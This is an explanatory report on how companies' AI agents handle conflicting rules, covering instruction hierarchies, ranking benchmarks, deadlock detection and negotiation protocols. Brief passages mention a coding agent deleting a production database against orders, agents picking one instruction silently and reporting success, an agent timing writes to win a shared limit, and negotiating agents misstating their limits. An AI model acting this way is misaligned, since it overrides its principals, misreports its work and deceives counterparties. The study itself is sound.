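Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should also distinguish between Anthropic, operators and users, and trust them in roughly that order. Anthropic does not present this as a strict hierarchy, since users have some protections that operators cannot remove. When an operator gives conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. This resembles deny-overrides, whereas OpenAI favours the later instruction. If the hospital forbade payment before inspection in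 one message and allowed it in a later one, an agent on OpenAI's model should pay and an agent on Anthropic's should probably wait. A company that changes its model supplier may therefore change how its rules combine without editing any of them.

Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions from anyone who is not its principal, including other AI agents, as information rather than as orders it must follow. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should be courteous to AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat them with suspicion if they prove hostile. This is sensible guidance for a purchasing agent and might prevent some of the retaliation in Anthropic's turf-war experiment, but it does not settle whose rule should yield when the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent conflict.

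Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the model should default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict. Anthropic points out that Claude can always satisfy all its absolute prohibitions at once by refusing. Being able to fall back on inaction is good for the gravest harms, but it doesn't complete the hospital's order or settle the retention period.

### How reliably models follow a ranking

Once the principals have agreed on a precedence rule, their agents still have to follow it. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, Newsroom America reported. Researchers have also measured how well models follow other rankings.

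Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, argue that five levels are too few for real agents, which may take instructions from configuration files, tools, other agents and several people in one chat. In their 853-task test, ManyIH-Bench, each instruction has a number, and the model is told that the lower number wins. In the 427 coding tasks, the model writes a short program under twelve style instructions with up to twelve ranks. Many of these instructions conflict, such as indenting by two spaces and indenting by four. The other 426 tasks come from the instructions of 46 real agents and use up to seven ranks. To pass a task, a model must obey every instruction that should win, and in the coding tasks its program must also work.

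Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the thirteen models tested, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. Zhang and colleagues estimate, based on a human check of the tasks, that a perfect model would pass at least about 80%.

The scoring is strict, so the figures understate how well the models judge any single conflict. A coding task has about six winning style instructions. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 passed about 61% of these tasks, which corresponds to roughly 92% per instruction if the errors were independent and all concerned style. An error in about one of every twelve conflicts would still be far too many for a hospital that places thousands of orders.

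The averages are less worrying than the models' sensitivity to changes that should not matter to a system that is really applying a ranking. Going from six ranks with no conflicts to twelve ranks with up to eleven conflicts lowered performance by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the number of instructions the models had to satisfy stayed the same. Writing the ranks as scores in which the higher number wins, instead of as places in which the lower number wins, lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the coding tasks by about 8 points each. When the researchers shifted the priority scores by up to 3 without changing their order, at least 8% of results flipped between pass and fail for five of the six models tested. The models date from early 2026 and stronger ones have replaced them, so current performance may well be higher.

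In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied what determines which instruction a model follows when it does not simply follow the ranking. Their benchmark, WhoWins, contains 1,080 scenarios in which a reply can satisfy only one of the instructions. For example, each instruction may require a different capitalisation of a field name. They kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position, its label and the role of the message containing it. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

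The position of conflicting lines strongly affected which one won. When two lines shared one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either line obeyed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. An operator's line at the start lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them in the gpt-oss models when the model acted at all. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, an operator's policy won 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it came first in the system message, the place reserved for it, than when the same text came first as a labelled message from a user.

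Stating the ranking helped the larger models. Qwen3.5-27B followed a declared ranking about 94% of the time with its reasoning switched off, compared with about 51% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. But for every model, Laddha and colleagues could rule out 95% compliance among usable replies, even when the ranking had only two levels.

The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. At most 2.92% of the replies that picked one of two instructions flagged or hedged the choice, according to a phrase search that may have missed some. Such an agent would pay the supplier early or late and report the task complete, and neither the ward manager nor the hospital would learn that their instructions had conflicted. These were open models, mostly much smaller than the best commercial ones, so the exact rates may not apply to other models. Any model is worth testing for the influence of instruction position,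 because an operator rearranging a prompt can easily change the position by accident.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for a company writing a rule into a prompt and trusting the model to obey it. The paper cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. For rules that can be stated exactly, such as who may alter a database, it recommends a formal policy language and an engine that the agent cannot bypass. AgenticRei follows the same principle, and a hospital's payment rule is exact enough to enforce this way. Better enforcement does not remove the conflict between the companies' rules, so each company's engine must contain the ranking that both agreed on, preferably the same copy.

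### Überlingen: two authorities and no clear ranking

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS ordered it to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had ordered. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

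Either crew's ranking could have prevented the collision if both crews had used it. If both had obeyed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level, since he had given it no instruction, and the Tupolev would probably have passed about a thousand feet below. They collided because one crew put the controller first and the other put TCAS first. This combination is the top row of the table on the two agents' rankings, except that here it led to a crash instead of a stall.

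In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, listed two immediate causes. Air traffic control had not noticed the loss of separation in time, and the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS order. The BFU also found that the rules for TCAS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were not standardised, incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The BFU also criticised the control company for tolerating a practice in which one controller worked alone at night while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had meanwhile reduced the warning functions of the working controller's radar and cut off the main telephone lines.

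The same conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's order to descend while TCAS ordered a climb. The evasive manoeuvre injured about a hundred people. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even when it conflicts with air traffic control, and ICAO changed its procedures to require this in November 2003.

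ICAO's new rule gave precedence to TCAS, the source that already took both aircraft into account. TCAS coordinates its orders between the two aircraft, while the controller could not see those orders and might be speaking to only one crew. Companies that choose a ranking for their agents could apply the same test by preferring a decision that binds both agents, such as an agreed order of steps, to an instruction that reaches only one of them. The ranking also has to cover anyone else who can give orders. Under ICAO's procedures, for example, a controller who hears that a pilot is following TCAS must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

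### Who may set the ranking

ICAO could rank the rules because nearly every country belongs to it and its procedures shape the rules for all their airlines. The hospital and the supplier have no such body above them. Their agents cannot set the ranking themselves, because an agent that agrees to put the other organization's rule first has waived its own principal's hard constraint. The ranking has to come from a contract between the two organizations, the terms of a platform both have accepted, or the law.

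A contract is the most direct of these. Commercial contracts often contain an order-of-precedence clause, which lists the documents that make up the agreement and sets which prevails if they conflict. The companies could write a similar clause for their agents' rules, and it need not always favor the same side. The hospital's inspection rule might come first for small orders and the supplier's payment rule for large ones. A company that accepts such a clause has narrowed its own rule, so its agent does not break that rule by following the clause. This holds only if the signer had authority to change the rule and the operator then updates the agent's instructions to match.

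Companies ran into version B's difficulty long before they had agents. A buyer sends an order and the seller sends a confirmation, each on a form stating that the sender's own terms prevail. Lawyers call this the battle of the forms. English courts have tended to apply the last set of terms that the other side accepted, for instance by performing the contract. In the United States, many courts strike out the conflicting terms and fill the gap from the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of sales law that the states have adopted. The Code's defaults generally make payment due when the buyer receives the goods and let the buyer inspect them before paying. If the two companies had a contract but their forms conflicted on this point, those defaults would favour the hospital's order of events, but they would not oblige the supplier to make a contract on such terms.

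A platform can impose one ranking on thousands of companies, so that each pair doesn't have to negotiate its own. Its authority comes from the companies' consent to its terms, and that consent may mean little if they have nowhere else to trade. The platform also has its own interests. If it earns a fee on each completed sale, it would gain from rules that favour completion over caution. The principal that bears the added risk is the one who should be asked whether the ranking is fair.

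Neither a contract nor a platform can override a statute. If the supplier's 90 days come from a law and the hospital's 30 days are company policy, only the hospital can agree to yield. Some laws specify which rule takes precedence. The European Union's data-protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but makes an exception where European or national law requires an organisation to keep it. The hardest case is when each company's time period comes from a different country's law and neither law makes an exception for the other. The companies then cannot resolve the conflict with a private precedence rule. They can reorganise the work so that one of the laws no longer applies, for example by keeping separate records, or decline the transaction.

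## Detecting a stall at run time and breaking it

A precedence rule settles only the conflicts that somebody foresaw. Others appear once the agents are working, so a system also needs a way to detect and end stalls. Database designers have worked on both problems since the 1970s, because programs that share a database lock records and then wait for one another. Their methods for finding deadlocks apply fairly well to AI agents, but their methods for ending them mostly fail when the cause is a conflict of rules.

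### Who is waiting for whom

The standard tool is the wait-for graph. It has a point for every party and an arrow from each party to any other that it is waiting for. To see one with three parties, add a carrier to version B. The hospital waits for the carrier to deliver goods it can inspect, the carrier waits for the supplier to hand them over, and the supplier waits for the hospital to pay:

hospital → carrier → supplier → hospital

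Knapp explains in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* (1987) that whether a ring like this is a deadlock depends on what each party needs. Any ring is a deadlock if every party needs something from all those it is waiting for, but the ring may be harmless if a party needs an answer from only one of them. Suppose the supplier will ship once it has either the hospital's payment or a bank's guarantee. This adds a second arrow, from the supplier to the bank. The ring is still there, but if the bank issues the guarantee, the supplier ships and the order goes ahead.

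The order deadlocks only if the bank is also blocked, for example because it is waiting for the hospital's inspection report. The four parties then form a knot, meaning that any party reachable from another by following the arrows also has a path back to it. A monitor that looks only for rings would raise a false alarm when the bank is free to act. Real contracts often mix the two kinds of waiting. The hospital may need both the goods and a safety certificate, while the supplier accepts either payment or a guarantee. Knapp notes that no familiar graph pattern marks a deadlock in such mixed cases, although algorithms for them exist.

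A party can also be stuck without belonging to the ring. A ward's stock agent waiting for the hospital's gloves will wait as long as the purchasing agent does, but a search for rings may never report it.

Drawing the graph is easy when one coordinator plans for all the agents. In *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans the moves of video-game characters and writes each dependence on a teammate as an explicit wait step. The software builds the graph from these steps, searches it for rings at every frame of the game, and prompts the model for a new plan when it finds one. The hospital, the carrier and the supplier have no common planner, and each knows only its own waits.

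### Finding a ring with probes

*Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Haas and Misra, 1983) showed how parties can find a ring without anyone seeing the whole graph. They pass along short messages called probes, each of the form (*i*, *j*, *k*), where *i* is the party that started the search, *j* is the sender and *k* is the receiver. The receiver accepts the probe only if it is idle, has not already recorded that *i* depends on it, and has not yet given *j* everything *j* asked for. Otherwise it discards the probe.

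With H for the hospital, C for the carrier and S for the supplier, the search in version B runs as follows.

1. The hospital's agent has been idle for longer than a set time T. It is waiting for the carrier, so it sends the carrier the probe (H, H, C).
2. The carrier's agent is idle, has no record of this search and has not delivered the goods, so it accepts. It records that the hospital depends on it and sends (H, C, S) to the supplier, for which it is waiting.
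3. The supplier's agent is idle too and has not handed over the goods. It records that the hospital depends on it and sends (H, S, H) to the hospital, whose payment it is waiting for.
4. The hospital's agent receives a probe from a search that it started itself. The chain of waits has come back to it, so it declares a deadlock.

If the supplier had been packing the goods, its agent would have discarded the probe and the hospital would have heard nothing. An agent deletes its records when it resumes work, so old information cannot affect a later search. A search uses at most one probe in each direction between any two parties that deal with each other, and this one uses three in total.

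The choice of T matters more than the number of messages. If T is shorter than the usual delivery time, the agents will send probes for every order. If T is a month, the hospital may run out of gloves before the agents send any.

For parties that need only one of several answers, Chandy and colleagues use queries and replies instead. The hospital sends a query to everyone it is waiting for and declares a deadlock only if they all reply. An idle party that receives its first query passes it on to everyone it is waiting for, and replies only after all of them have replied. A working party does not reply. While the bank is preparing its guarantee, it does not reply to the supplier, so the supplier does not reply to the carrier, the carrier does not reply to the hospital, and the hospital does not declare a deadlock.

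Both methods depend on each party knowing what it is waiting for, and Chandy and colleagues warn that detection may fail if a party gets this wrong. A language model might describe an unpaid invoice as "awaiting bank confirmation" when the real obstacle is the hospital's inspection rule. Getting the reason for the wait from the software that enforces the rule would be safer than relying on the model's description. A crashed agent cannot forward probes, so the system needs a separate way to detect crashes.

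### False alarms and private information

Suppose a trading platform uses companies' reports to build a graph of who is waiting for whom. A late report can make it detect a deadlock that never existed. On Monday the supplier reports that it is waiting for the hospital to confirm an address. On Tuesday the hospital confirms it and the supplier starts packing. On Wednesday the hospital reports that it is waiting for the carrier, and the carrier reports that it is waiting for the supplier. If the supplier's update hasn't arrived by then, the graph still shows the supplier waiting for the hospital, and the platform finds a cycle among the three.

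Database researchers call this a phantom deadlock. Knapp reports that many early algorithms were published with proofs but missed real deadlocks, reported phantoms, or did both. Florida State University's *Lecture #9* attributes one well-known algorithm's false reports to sites recording their waits at different times.

Chandy and colleagues proved that their algorithms report no phantom deadlocks if messages arrive in the order sent and a waiting party keeps waiting until it gets what it asked for. Knapp points out that no method can rule out phantoms if parties may abandon their work at any time. People at companies often do this, as when a buyer cancels a late order or a clerk pays an invoice by hand. A probe already on its way can then trigger a report of a deadlock that is over. A real deadlock does not go away by itself, so a second search is an easy safeguard before anyone cancels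 work.

Companies may also refuse to reveal what they are waiting for. In the methods that Knapp calls path-pushing, each site sends its part of the graph to its neighbours. A supplier's part would show which customers are behind on payment and which factory is late, and a customer could use that when negotiating prices. Even one wait can reveal a weakness. If the hospital reports that an urgent operation is waiting for the gloves, the supplier knows it can hold out for better terms.

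Probes reveal much less, since a company sends them only to parties it is already waiting for, and they contain three names. The supplier in the example does learn that the hospital is at the other end of the chain, though a random code could replace the hospital's name because only the hospital has to recognise it. But a company that silently discards probes looks the same as a busy one, so a platform that relies on probes would have to make forwarding them a condition of trading.

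Another option is to infer waits from outside the agents. *STCLocker* (2025), a method for testing self-driving cars, draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and the predicted paths suggest that the other is in its way. A shared order system could likewise treat "awaiting payment" as an arrow from the supplier to the hospital, though the arrow would not show which rule was holding up the payment.

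### Finding a livelock

A wait-for graph does not reveal a livelock, because its arrows start only from idle parties. In version C both agents are active, so either would discard a probe. No complete remedy exists because, as Chandy and colleagues note, deciding whether a busy process will ever finish amounts to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Practical monitors therefore look for signs of a loop.

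A repeated-state check stores recent states and raises an alarm when one recurs. In version C, the retention setting goes from 30 to 90 and back to 30, and the alarm goes off at the third reading. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) applies such a check to agents that a neural network steers across a crowded map. If an agent that has not reached its goal returns to a position it held a few steps earlier, the planner overrides the network and uses a simple default.

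Whoever designs the check has to decide what belongs to the state and how far back to look. If the state includes the time of day, it never repeats. If it consists only of the retention setting, the check also reacts when a clerk makes a typing error and corrects it, so it should probably wait until the setting has returned to an earlier value several times. Each round of the dispute between Wikipedia's Mathbot and FrescoBot took a month or two, so a check that covered only the past day would have missed it. The runaway book price on Amazon never returned to an earlier value, so the check would have missed it however far back it looked.

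A monitor can also look for repeated actions or for a state that has stopped changing. In version C, only the first check would work, because each agent repeats its own number and every write changes the setting.

Measures of progress can catch loops that never repeat. They need a number that improves only when the work does.

- For an order, it could be how many of the steps *order*, *ship*, *inspect* and *pay* are complete.
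- In version A, it could be the gap between the two offers. With offers of 60 and 7 days the gap is 53, and if it is still 53 after five rounds, the agents are stuck. If each round had to narrow it by at least one day, the offers would meet within 53 rounds.
- In version C, it could be how many of the two retention rules the setting satisfies. The answer is one before every reset and one after it.

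Counts of messages or successful changes would rise steadily in all these cases and look like progress. But even a good measure can mislead, because some useful work begins by undoing completed steps, as when the hospital returns a faulty delivery.

### Limits on one agent and limits on the whole loop

The simplest protection against endless work is a budget that caps the steps, time or money an agent may use. Budgets often fail when each agent has its own.

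Suppose the hospital and the supplier each allow their agent 20 steps per run and start it once an hour. The hospital's agent reads the setting, finds 90, writes 30, checks the result and stops after four steps. Half an hour later, the supplier's agent changes the setting back to 90 in the same way. After 30 days, the agents have made 1,440 changes, and no run has used more than a fifth of its step limit.

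Counting the changes to the setting would reveal the loop. If the shared system allowed six changes a week, whoever made them, the resets would stop within three hours, but the setting would keep the last value written. If the supplier's agent went first, the hospital's agent would make the sixth change and the setting would stay at 30. With a limit of seven, it would stay at 90. The limit would in effect give one agent precedence without anyone having chosen that, and an agent that knew the count could arrange to write last. It is safer for the system to call in people when a shared limit is reached.

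*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for missing limits on loops within individual software projects. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The tool reads an agent's source code without running it, works out which model calls, tools and messages can trigger one another in a cycle, and checks whether a limit covers each whole cycle. A language model then filters the candidates. IAL-Scan reported 74 possible unbounded loops across 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

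Seventeen of the confirmed cases were retries without a limit, and fourteen were conversations among agents with no cap on the number of turns. In an NVIDIA virtual assistant, for example, whenever the model returned an empty answer, the code asked it for "a real output" and called it again, without limit. Some projects may have a limit in the wrong place, such as a cap on an inner agent's turns, which does not stop an outer loop from restarting that agent. The researchers recommend that frameworks for building agents apply a default budget to the entire path, the same remedy as the count on the shared setting.

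The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those examined, but this is not the share of agents that run away in practice, because the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, not by watching them happen. They also found seven more loops that IAL-Scan had missed. They excluded loops where only the content fails to progress, such as a conversation that stays within all its limits but settles nothing. Another reason IAL-Scan would miss version C is that neither company's code has to contain a cycle, since the loop runs through a setting that both can change.

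Timeouts handle some of the remaining stalls, such as a call to a language model that never returns. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* leaves that problem to future work, though its workflows are otherwise free of deadlock by design. But an expired timeout shows only that the work is late, not that the agents are deadlocked.

### Breaking a deadlock over a resource

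Suppose two agents of one company both need to update a stock file and a price file. One agent has locked the stock file, the other has locked the price file, and each is waiting for the other to release its file. Designers have several standard ways to end or prevent this deadlock.

- Abort a victim: a monitor cancels one agent's task and releases its file. The other agent finishes, and the victim starts again.
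- Roll back: the monitor returns the victim to a saved point before it took the file, so that it loses less work.
- Wait-die: an agent may wait for a file that a younger task holds. If an older task holds the file, the agent must cancel its own task and restart it.
- Wound-wait: an agent forces a younger task to give up the file and restart, but waits if the holder is older.
- Fixed ordering: every agent must lock the stock file before the price file.
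- Random delay: both agents release what they hold and try again after a random pause. If each picks one of ten moments, they clash again with a probability of 1 in 10, and three times running with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

*System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems* (Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, 1978) introduced the two rules based on age. Under wait-die, only older tasks wait for younger ones, and under wound-wait, only younger tasks wait for older ones. Both rules prevent deadlock because a ring of tasks waiting for each other would require some task to be older than itself. A restarted task keeps its original age, so it eventually becomes the oldest and finishes.

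These methods suit database programs that finish in milliseconds, but language-model agents may hold a lock for minutes. *CoAgent* tested two classical approaches on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same objects. Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 4% faster than running the agents one at a time. The other approach let agents run freely and restarted those whose information had gone out of date. It was slower than running them one at a time and used 83% more tokens. *CoAgent*'s method notifies an agent of what has changed and lets it repair only the affected steps. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and used 15% more tokens.

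The rule for choosing which task to cancel can also consistently favour one side. If a monitor always cancels the task that has done less work, a company with short tasks will lose nearly every time. If it spares the oldest task instead, a company could gain seniority by opening requests before it needs anything.

### How well language models avoid deadlock: DPBench

*DPBench* shows how much the outcome depends on the procedure around the agents. In its version of the dining philosophers, each agent can take the fork on its left or right, release what it holds, or wait. A run lasts at most 30 turns. The benchmark tests five language models and a baseline that picks legal actions at random, with 20 or 30 runs per condition. The table gives the share of runs that deadlocked with five philosophers and no messages.

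| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, no language model did better than random choice. GPT-5.2 came closest, and with so few runs its result is statistically indistinguishable from that baseline. Identical agents tend to reach for the same side at the same moment, a pattern that random choice breaks. The 60% deadlock rate for Claude Opus 4.5 arose instead because it often chose to wait, so its runs reached the 30-turn limit, and *DPBench* counts such timeouts as deadlocks.

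The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with everyone still acting at once.

| Condition | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, five philosophers, no messages | 90% |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 100% |
| Prompt to consider what the neighbours will do | 5% |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two sometimes before taking a fork | 0% |
| Prompt with a fixed order: even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% |
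| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Memory of the last three turns | 85% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

One extra paragraph in the prompt was thus enough to remove the observed deadlocks. With five philosophers, the fixed order also produced the most meals, 0.73 per turn, compared with 0.28 for occasional waiting. Three rounds of messages produced 0.56 but needed four to five times as many model calls as the standard procedure. One round probably fails because the agents announce their plans simultaneously and cannot then adjust them. Llama 4 Maverick also did better in the larger group, where its deadlock rate fell from 76.7% to 16.7%.

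The prompt and multi-round message results come from a single model with 20 runs per condition, so a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Newer models may behave differently. *DPBench* also counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody can eat, even though a philosopher could still put one down. Its rates therefore measure how often agents block one another and don't show whether they could recover.

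*DPBench* tests how agents compete for forks, not how they handle incompatible rules. The fixed order in the prompt works because no philosopher already has a rule about which fork to take first. If every philosopher's principal required taking the left fork first, half the philosophers would have to break that rule to follow the prompt.

### Why a retry does not help when rules conflict

Cancelling a task frees whatever it holds but does not change the rules. If a monitor cancels the order in version B and the hospital places it again, the new order deadlocks for the same reason. The table shows how well each standard method works.

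| Method | Two agents need the same files | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort or roll back, then retry | One finishes, then the other | The new order deadlocks too | The resets resume when the cancelled agent restarts |
| Wait-die or wound-wait | No ring can form | The younger party restarts and meets the same rule | Age decides who restarts, and the resets resume |
| Fixed ordering | No ring can form | One company must give up its rule | The company that writes last gets its value |
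| Random delay | The agents soon miss each other | No step is permitted at any time | Only the timing of the resets changes |

Automatic retries can make a deadlock worse by turning it into a livelock. If the hospital's agent cancels and resubmits any order that has been pending for three days, it will do so indefinitely, and its log will show an expired order handled correctly each time.

Livelocks are easier to end when the agents' tasks are compatible. *CoAgent* gives an example in which one agent must set *x* to half of *y* and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each has to redo its work whenever the other changes a number, they never stop. Starting from 8 and 8, they write 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on. If the first agent ranks ahead of the second and need not react to it, *x* becomes 4, *y* becomes 2, and both are finished. This works because each agent only has to complete its task once.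 The retention rules in version C apply at all times, so the second company's write breaks the first company's rule. A fixed order ends the resets only if the earlier company agrees to leave the result alone, which makes the order a precedence rule.

A retry can still help identify the cause if the software that enforces the rules records which rule blocked each step. If the same rule blocks the step again when nobody else is using the resource, the agent should stop retrying.

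### Actions that nobody can undo

Cancelling a task is harmless only if the task has had no lasting effects. For longer jobs, designers use sagas, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a series of small transactions, each with an operation that undoes its effects. A refund would compensate for a payment and a return for a shipment. But compensation is a new action, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it needs its own permissions and can fail. It can also deadlock. If the hospital returns goods only after a refund and the supplier refunds only after a return, undoing the order gets stuck just as version B did.

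*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that companies classify actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for non-compensable ones. Reserving stock is compensable. Shipping gloves is only partially compensable, because somebody pays the freight both ways. Sending an email is non-compensable, because nobody can unsend it.

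An agent's memory is easy to rewind, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes, but its effects on the world may not be. So if a monitor restores the hospital's agent to a point before it paid, the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, describes this kind of duplicated action after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back.

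A system can instead hold back irreversible actions until the conflict is settled. *Cordon* (2026) applies an agent's local changes provisionally and can delay outside effects, such as messages. *CoAgent* holds any change that it cannot reverse until every agent ahead in the order has finished. In version B the companies' own rules already have this effect. Neither the payment nor the shipment can go ahead, so the deadlock delays the gloves but leaves nothing to undo.

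Version C is more dangerous because the system may delete records while the agents are still resetting the period. *CoAgent* has tools save what they need to reverse a change before making it. A saved copy of the records would protect the supplier, but it would also keep the records beyond the hospital's 30 days. Pausing deletions as soon as a monitor detects the loop has the same drawback. Neither agent has the authority to accept longer retention on the hospital's behalf, so the companies need to agree before deployment on what happens to the records when a loop is detected.

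## Negotiation: looking for an outcome inside both sets of rules

Agents that negotiate look for a different step or value that both sets of rules allow, whereas agents that retry repeat a step that the rules forbid. Negotiation can succeed only if such an option exists or the principals change their rules to allow one.

### Bargaining by concession

Bargainers commonly open with what suits them best and then move towards each other. The monotonic concession protocol gives exact rules for doing this. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) sets out the rules for two agents.

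1. The agents share a finite list of possible agreements. For each agent, every item on the list has a utility, a number that measures how good that agreement is for its principal. No utility is negative, and a failure to agree counts as zero for both.
2. In each round, both agents make an offer at the same time. The opening offers may be anything on the list.
3. After that, an agent either repeats its last offer or concedes, which means making a new offer with a higher utility for the other side.
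4. The agents have a deal when one offer is at least as good for the other agent as that agent's own current offer. If this holds for both offers, a coin toss picks one.
5. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation ends without agreement.

These rules prevent the livelock in version A, in which the agents propose 60 days and 7 days forever. The talks would end the first time both agents repeated their offers. The agents also can't concede forever, because the list is finite and each concession is better for the other side than the offer before it.

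But talks that end quickly may still fail, even with seventeen workable periods on the list. The protocol leaves open who should concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed an answer in 1930, which compares what each agent *i* would lose by accepting the other's offer with what it would lose if the talks broke down:

Zᵢ = (uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(xⱼ)) / uᵢ(xᵢ)

Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is agent *i*'s utility from its own offer, and uᵢ(xⱼ) is its utility from the other agent's offer. Zeuthen called Z the willingness to risk conflict. It is close to 1 when the other side's offer is hardly better than no deal. The economist John Harsanyi later interpreted it more precisely as the highest chance of a breakdown at which holding out is still worthwhile.

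Under the Zeuthen strategy, the agent with the lower Z concedes just enough to make the other agent's Z the lower of the two. If the Z values are equal, both agents concede.

### Version A, offer by offer

Suppose the hospital and the supplier have compared their rules, so both agents know that any period from 14 to 30 days is permitted. The supplier prefers longer periods because old records help it settle disputes, and the hospital prefers shorter ones because it has less data to protect. Let the supplier's utility for a period of *d* days be *d* − 4 points and the hospital's be 32 − *d* points. As the period increases from 14 to 30 days, the supplier's utility rises from 10 to 26 and the hospital's falls from 18 to 2.

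| Round | Supplier's offer | Hospital's offer | Supplier's Z | Hospital's Z | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 14 days | 0.62 | 0.89 | Supplier |
| 2 | 21 | 14 | 0.41 | 0.39 | Hospital |
| 3 | 21 | 16 | 0.29 | 0.31 | Supplier |
| 4 | 19 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | Hospital |
| 5 | 19 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.07 (slightly higher) | Supplier |
| 6 | 18 | 18 | | | Agreement |

In round 1, the supplier's agent would lose 16 of its 26 points by accepting 14 days, and the hospital's agent would lose 16 of its 18 by accepting 30 days. The supplier has more to lose from a breakdown, so its agent concedes. An offer of 22 days would only make the two fractions equal, so it offers 21.

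The agents settle on 18 days, four below the midpoint of the range. The hospital does better because long periods are worth little to it, so its agent can credibly risk a breakdown in the talks.

The condition Z₁ ≤ Z₂ can be rearranged as

u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₂) × u₂(x₂).

In other words, the agent whose offer gives the smaller product of the two utilities concedes. The opening offers have products of 52 and 180. Eighteen days gives 14 × 14 = 196, the highest on the list. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, credits Harsanyi with proving that two agents using this strategy always end at the highest product, so no other agreement would be better for one without being worse for the other. John Nash had derived this solution from axioms in 1950, and Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same one in 1982 by studying agents who take turns making offers and lose something by delay (*Do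 LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, 2026).

The strategy has a weakness in the last step. If the hospital valued every period one point less, 17 and 18 days would tie for the highest product, and the agents could arrive at those two offers with equal Z. Both should then concede, although one concession is enough. An agent that expects the other to follow the strategy gains by refusing to concede, but if both refuse, they lose the deal over a single day. Endriss describes a simpler protocol without this weakness, in which each agent submits one proposal and the proposal with the higher product is adopted. In the original example, both agents would immediately submit 18 days.

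Both methods assume the agents know each other's utilities. In version A, an agent can make a concession knowing only that the hospital wants fewer days and the supplier wants more, but it can't calculate the other side's Z from that.

Either agent can also gain by lying. In Endriss's example, two postal workers have letters for the same two addresses and can walk less by sharing the work. Each expects to save 3 units of distance if both are honest, but if one hides a letter, the calculation assigns him the better route, and he saves 4 while his colleague saves 2. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) stress that the rules of interaction matter especially when different people have designed the machines.

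In version A, the supplier's agent could claim that its minimum is 20 days instead of 14. The list would then start at 20, and the agents would settle there, giving the supplier two more points. The supplier never imposed that minimum, but the hospital's agent has no way to tell. If the hospital's agent also claimed a maximum of 19 days, the list would be empty, and the talks would fail even though both companies could accept anything from 14 to 30 days.

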